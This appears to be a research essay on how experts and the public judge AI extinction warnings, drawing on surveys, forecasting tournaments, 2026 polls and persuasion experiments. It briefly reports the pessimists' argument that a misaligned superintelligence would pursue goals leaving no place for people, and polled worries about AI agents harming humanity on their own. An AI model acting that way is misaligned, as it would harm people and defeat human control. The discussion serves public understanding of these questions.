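Small changes of wording can produce enormous changes in estimates of unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others were shown examples of how likely some rare events are and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

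Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, though their training in mathematics may reduce the effect. Their own results contain a smaller inconsistency. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but the group asked about losing control gave higher estimates.

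*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, is a critic of the focus on extinction. Of the 3,718 researchers who answered this question, only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 10 per cent for misuse, 9 per cent for misinformation and 7 per cent for jobs. Worries about alignment and control were counted separately, at 4 per cent, as were worries about people losing power over their lives, at 1 per cent. Including both would raise the total to at most about 8 per cent.

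This result is compatible with a 5 per cent median for extinction, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about other things. But it shows that extinction is far from the main concern of most AI researchers, which someone who followed only the public quarrel might not guess. Participation was also low in this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The replies they analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited.

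AI researchers at companies were more likely than other AI researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. One would expect the opposite if company staff exaggerated the danger to sell products.

### Safety researchers and their colleagues

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers held much stronger views than the others, as these average ratings show, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

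| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

This result fits the critics' prediction better, because the people whose jobs depend on the danger were the most worried about it. A job in AI safety might make someone more anxious, but anxious people are also more likely to look for such a job, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. The safety group was also tiny, about ten people at most, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded Field's work.

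Field thinks that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

The difference was bigger between respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and those who were not. Only 15 per cent of those who knew the subject fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

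Unfamiliarity with AI safety may explain some of the scepticism, but people who find the subject silly also have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages can't teach much, but the warnings should have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause. The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning.

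### Specialists against trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events, mostly in politics and international affairs. Few of them have careers that depend on AI being dangerous or safe, so their views test the critics' prediction better than those of AI professors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the groups would converge on good predictions, but they mostly didn't.

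Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records and the least at stake, therefore put the risk at about an eighth of the specialists' figure. Their estimate is still about 1 in 260, which would be an intolerable risk of extinction from almost anything else.

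Later events have tested some of their other predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found the superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters were more surprised by progress in AI, having given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to advances that then happened, compared with the specialists' 24.6 per cent.

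The superforecasters may therefore have underestimated the risk of extinction because they underestimated the technology. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because someone who expected every possible advance would score well on a list that includes only advances that happened. A specialist can also be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether it will kill people.

People who worry about AI can forecast its progress well, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do everything people can would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts of AI's 2025 scores on tests of AI research were mostly accurate.

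### What divides the two camps

Koçak and colleagues analysed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast to measure what optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed over. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else they disagreed on. About 40 per cent of these were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and 11 per cent were about values. Only 19 per cent were about present facts, although such facts made up 39 per cent of the speakers' premises.

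Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by hostile AI systems the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new inventions have always led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because its software would have to run without faults for a century or more while rewriting itself.

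Twelve speakers made the pessimists' most common argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Ten optimists answered that nobody has a credible way to build a superintelligence soon. Others said that because people design AI, it lacks the dangerous drives that evolution gave animals. Field found a similar division between researchers who see future AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent with its own aims.

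Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and Koçak and colleagues used language models to find the arguments, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. An earlier project that brought worried and unworried experts together for months of discussion also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not morality. Self-interest may still affect which forecasts people believe. Owning shares in an AI company might make it easier for a researcher to believe that progress will be gradual enough to manage, and having a safety grant might make it harder.

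## How the public judges the warnings and the people who give them

A voter can believe that AI might kill everyone, distrust the company head who says so, and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. Belief, trust and priority are separate, so a poll that measures one of them is weak evidence about the other two. Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of seeking power are mainly attacking trust in the advocates. This weakens belief in the danger only if people who stop trusting the advocates also stop believing their warnings.

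### How many people believe the warnings

In 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about human extinction. YouGov did so in March. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June (Jain, *NEW POLL*, 2026). Three more polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. The research firm Public First ran one for Politico (TheBlaze, *Poll*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published its own, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran theirs in October (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

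| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
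| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

(Only the words in quotation marks are exact.)

The highest figure, Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, comes from the least demanding question. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone could truthfully say they were somewhat concerned that it "could potentially" do so. On the stricter questions, between 27 and 37 per cent of people called extinction likely, a high risk, or at least a significant one.

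Voters who call extinction likely are presumably putting the chance above 50 per cent. The median estimate among the AI researchers whom Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2023 was 5 per cent. So a substantial minority of the public is much more pessimistic than the typical researcher. This fits the critics' complaint that people are more afraid than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't show that advocates caused the fear. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota lorry driver, mentioned *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI, but his main worry was that self-driving lorries would take his job.

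Most people also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction, which came last among the risks in the October poll. In that poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65 per cent of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing it on their own.

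### Opinion before and after September 2026

Different wordings can also change the answer to a general question about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give badly misleading results. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random and got 3 per cent. (YouGov's panel is opt-in, although the company selects and weights its respondents to resemble the population.)

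In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the margins varied widely. In Pew's, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle option. In the October poll, people had to choose between good and bad for society, and 57 per cent chose bad while 42 per cent chose good.

Some survey results don't fit the pattern in Roser's title. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse. People may well welcome AI in a laboratory and dislike it at work. Even so, 70 per cent of the same respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes.

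Public opinion seems to have changed little after the alarm of September, which suggests that the alarm did not create the public's fear. In February, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question in the autumn, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differ slightly, since 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

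Comparisons between polls by the same pollster are more reliable, and they support the same conclusion. In March, 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which is within sampling error.

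The larger change in opinion came earlier and more slowly. In Pew's 2021 survey, about twice as many Americans were concerned about AI as were excited by it. By June 2026 more than five times as many were, though Pew had reworded the question slightly. Warnings of catastrophe spread widely in those years, but so did chatbots, fake images, data centres, and layoffs that employers blamed on AI, so polls can't show how much of the change the advocates caused.

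### What makes a speaker credible

Psychologists have studied since the 1940s why people believe some speakers and not others. They usually divide credibility into perceived expertise, which is whether the speaker seems to know the truth, and perceived trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker seems willing to tell it. The accusation against AI safety advocates attacks their expertise by claiming they cannot build AI, and their trustworthiness by claiming they want power.

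In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss of Yale published the best-known early experiment on how trust in a source affects persuasion. They gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible, for example, came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23 per cent of students changed their opinion in the article's direction when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 per cent when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students remembered what the articles said but no longer connected it with who had said it. Later researchers found that this delayed effect occurs only under certain conditions. Where it occurs, an accusation against a speaker will wear off unless critics keep repeating it.

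Speakers can also gain credibility by arguing against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with a fictional convict, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors had too much power, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when both argued that prosecutors needed more. Listeners presumably decided that a criminal who said this most likely believed it.

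Coxon had both advantages. He had trained models at two leading companies, and he gave up equity when he left one of them to criticise it. But credibility alone doesn't explain why his posts spread so widely, since earlier resignations had drawn far less attention.

Company heads are harder to judge. A chief executive who asks the government to slow his industry down seems to be arguing against his own interest, which makes him more persuasive, like a convict who argues for stronger prosecutors. Critics who allege regulatory capture remove that advantage by suggesting that he would profit from the rules. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, for example, argues that giant companies could easily afford the embedded evaluators Dario Amodei proposes and start-ups could not. A reader who accepts this will see Amodei's essay as self-interested and find it less persuasive than the same essay by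 somebody with nothing to sell.

People do seem to give a company credit when it has obviously lost something by taking a stand. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) summarises spoken answers that the consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded from 1,087 Americans that spring. In one question, Slingshot told them that Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. But they were praising a decision about military use, and may not have believed Anthropic's warnings about losing control of AI.

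### Whom people trust on AI

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 45 per cent had no trust in them and 29 per cent had not much, while 21 per cent had some and 3 per cent had a lot. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27 per cent of people in a Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

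Low trust doesn't mean that people believe the accusation. Some may distrust Amodei because they think the warnings are a trick, and others because they believe the warnings and are appalled that he builds the technology anyway. Both groups would give Quinnipiac the same answer but want opposite things from the government.

Slingshot Strategies came closer to separating belief in a warning from trust in the person giving it. Its survey quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. His warning impressed many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several said, unprompted, that warning about AI while building it was contradictory. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better qualified than most. Musk is an unusual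 test, however, because many people judged his AI company mainly by what they already thought of him.

Nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Many would have expected job losses whoever predicted them, so they needn't have trusted him to agree. Discrediting company heads may therefore not calm the public, since people can find support for the same fear in their own workplaces.

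The American public also distrusts the government on AI. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a Fox News poll from early 2026 in which 63 per cent of registered voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. In the autumn, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Some of that disapproval probably reflects general dislike of Trump rather than a considered rejection of his claim that the risks are a hoax.

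Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters were asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry's narrow lead is surprising given how little people trust it. Perhaps some voters thought that only the companies understood the technology well enough to oversee it, whether or not they were honest.

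Most people respond to this shortage of trustworthy candidates by asking for outside checks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. A critic who persuades the public that AI companies are untrustworthy may therefore strengthen the demand for regulation. David Sacks wanted his audience to conclude that Anthropic's proposals were a trap, but a voter can just as easily conclude that somebody other than Anthropic should write the rules. One of Kinzinger's readers, for example, agreed that the company heads were spreading panic to make money, and wanted AI experts with no ties to the companies to help write the guidelines.

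The public trusts scientists in general much more. In an October 2024 Pew survey, 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests. The question wasn't about AI, and researchers paid by the industry might score lower. Opinions about campaign groups are probably much less settled. Most people in the Slingshot Strategies poll knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, so few can have had a firm view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

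### Beating China as a rival concern

Opponents of regulation warn that China will win the AI race, and pollsters have asked people to weigh that concern against fears about AI. When Fox made voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said developing AI safely mattered more than keeping America ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the reverse.

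These questions make the two aims look like alternatives, but many people want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. Very few want to stop AI completely, and most prefer to slow it down. People who want to slow AI and also beat China may not have thought about what they would do if the two aims conflicted, the question that divides Amodei from the administration.

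Support for slowing down also depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, 48 per cent were for a pause, 31 per cent were against, and the rest were unsure. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, and 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad. Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can't fairly count that 47 per cent as supporters.

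### Belief without urgency

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2 per cent did both. About two-thirds of those who named AI must have done so for another reason, such as jobs.

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" whether AI ends humanity is too harsh. Voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may name the cost of living without being indifferent to extinction. Some may think no politician could do anything about it. Others may have said "likely" without much thought, in which case the belief itself is shallow.

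Attention rose quickly after Coxon's resignation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that the importance voters gave to AI had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Lawmakers reacted more strongly than voters. Nate Soares said he used to struggle to get their attention, but a meeting he had arranged with one representative that month drew about six representatives, who wanted to know how much time was left.

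People who act on their worries about AI have mostly done so by opposing data centres near their homes. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data centre planned near a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developers dropped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Americans have also filled town halls to oppose data centres, and two-thirds of Americans oppose building more anywhere in the country. Opponents mainly complain about electricity bills, water and noise.

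Fear of extinction is common, but it has brought campaigners few votes and only small crowds, which fits poorly with the theory that advocates gain power by frightening people. Their influence has come more from donors, expertise and direct contact with officials. For example, a team of three at ControlAI used warnings about extinction to win public backing from more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

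### Experiments on which warnings move people

A poll can show that people who fear extinction seldom act on that fear. To learn whether a different warning would have led them to act, researchers have to randomly assign people different messages and compare the results.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published such a trial in March 2026. It assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, having registered its plan in advance, and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where the most effective topic scored 100, the results included:

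| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last of all the topics. The score of 14 is relative and does not mean that 14 per cent of readers took action. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the experiment measured some behaviour as well as intentions. But signing a petition at the end of a survey is easy, and few of these people will have gone on to join a campaign.

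Social Change Lab did not claim to be neutral. In a funding request for a smaller experiment of this kind on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". But flattering results would not help campaigners, and these results were discouraging for anyone who wanted to talk about extinction.

This is probably the British study that Andrew Ng cited in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He doesn't name it, but he was writing in the same month and says that environmental concerns worked better than extinction. His remark about job losses and harm to children fits the British trial less well, because jobs came well below the environment and the trial had no separate topic for children and AI companions. The remark fits the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues better, so Ng may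 have been combining several sources.

The American test and the British trial had similar results on extinction but different results on jobs, which the Americans put first. This may reflect a national difference, but the researchers also measured different things. The Americans said which message they found most compelling, while the British said what they would do. People can be very worried about losing their jobs to AI but see no obvious way to prevent it, whereas they can object to a planned data centre at a planning meeting.

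Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction don't move people. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, as AI's abilities may, and they have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with, whereas most know someone who has lost a job. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't confirm them. People might also ignore the warning because they don't believe it.

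Companies and their advisers test messages too. For *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK*, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) ran a randomised trial for the consultancy Teneo to test which arguments about AI change attitudes. They surveyed 2,004 British adults and separately polled 102 members of Parliament.

### Whether frightening messages work

A warning of extinction is a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 people. Most of the research was on health topics such as smoking or vaccination. On average, the frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none. This means that someone who had seen the frightening message would be more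 persuaded than someone who hadn't about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

Fear works, but only modestly. Tannenbaum and her colleagues found that it works better when the message also includes something people can do about the threat and an assurance that doing it will help. They also found that it works better when people have to act only once, as with a vaccination, than when they have to keep changing their behaviour. An anti-smoking advertisement can include a telephone number for people who want to quit. Advocates who warn about superintelligence can ask people to write to a politician, but they can't honestly promise that writing will avert the danger.

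The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals made people less willing to act. Some psychologists had thought that frightening people without offering a remedy would backfire, because people would deny the danger to feel better. The finding is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction puts people off AI safety altogether, but few of the experiments involved a danger nobody had ever seen, so the results may not carry over to AI.

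Warnings can change what people say they believe. *Paper Summary* describes an early study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, conducted as ten surveys of 50 participants each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they saw a news item. The researchers counted any increase as success and concluded that the media could effectively raise awareness. However, some participants may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the surveys were too small to rank the news items reliably.

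Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran a much larger test of whether stories about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophe and others headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. People in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich says that respondents clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from tangible problems.

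This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to ordinary readers, but the experiments measured only the effect of a few headlines, and years of them might have a larger effect.

### Changing the messenger

In an experiment, Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and his colleagues showed people positive or negative messages about AI and energy, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising AI, but who delivered them made very little difference. The researchers say that earlier studies found the same. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond differently to the same warning from a scientist, a campaigner and a company head, as research on credibility suggests they would.

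Scientists and journalists may be too similar for this test to show much. A reader has no particular reason to think that either profits from a claim about electricity. The critics' accusation depends on a much greater contrast, between someone who gains from being believed and someone who doesn't. Hovland and Weiss compared a celebrated physicist with a Soviet newspaper, an extreme contrast, and found a large effect.

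Barnes, Johnston and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how the accusation might affect people, though they tested claims from other sciences, not warnings about AI. Telling people that a scientist had a conflict of interest reduced their belief in his claim about as much as telling them he had committed fraud. If people treat warnings about AI in the same way, pointing out that Amodei owns shares in Anthropic might harm his credibility nearly as much as proving that he lied. The same could apply to Jensen Huang, who says there is too much alarm and owns shares in Nvidia.
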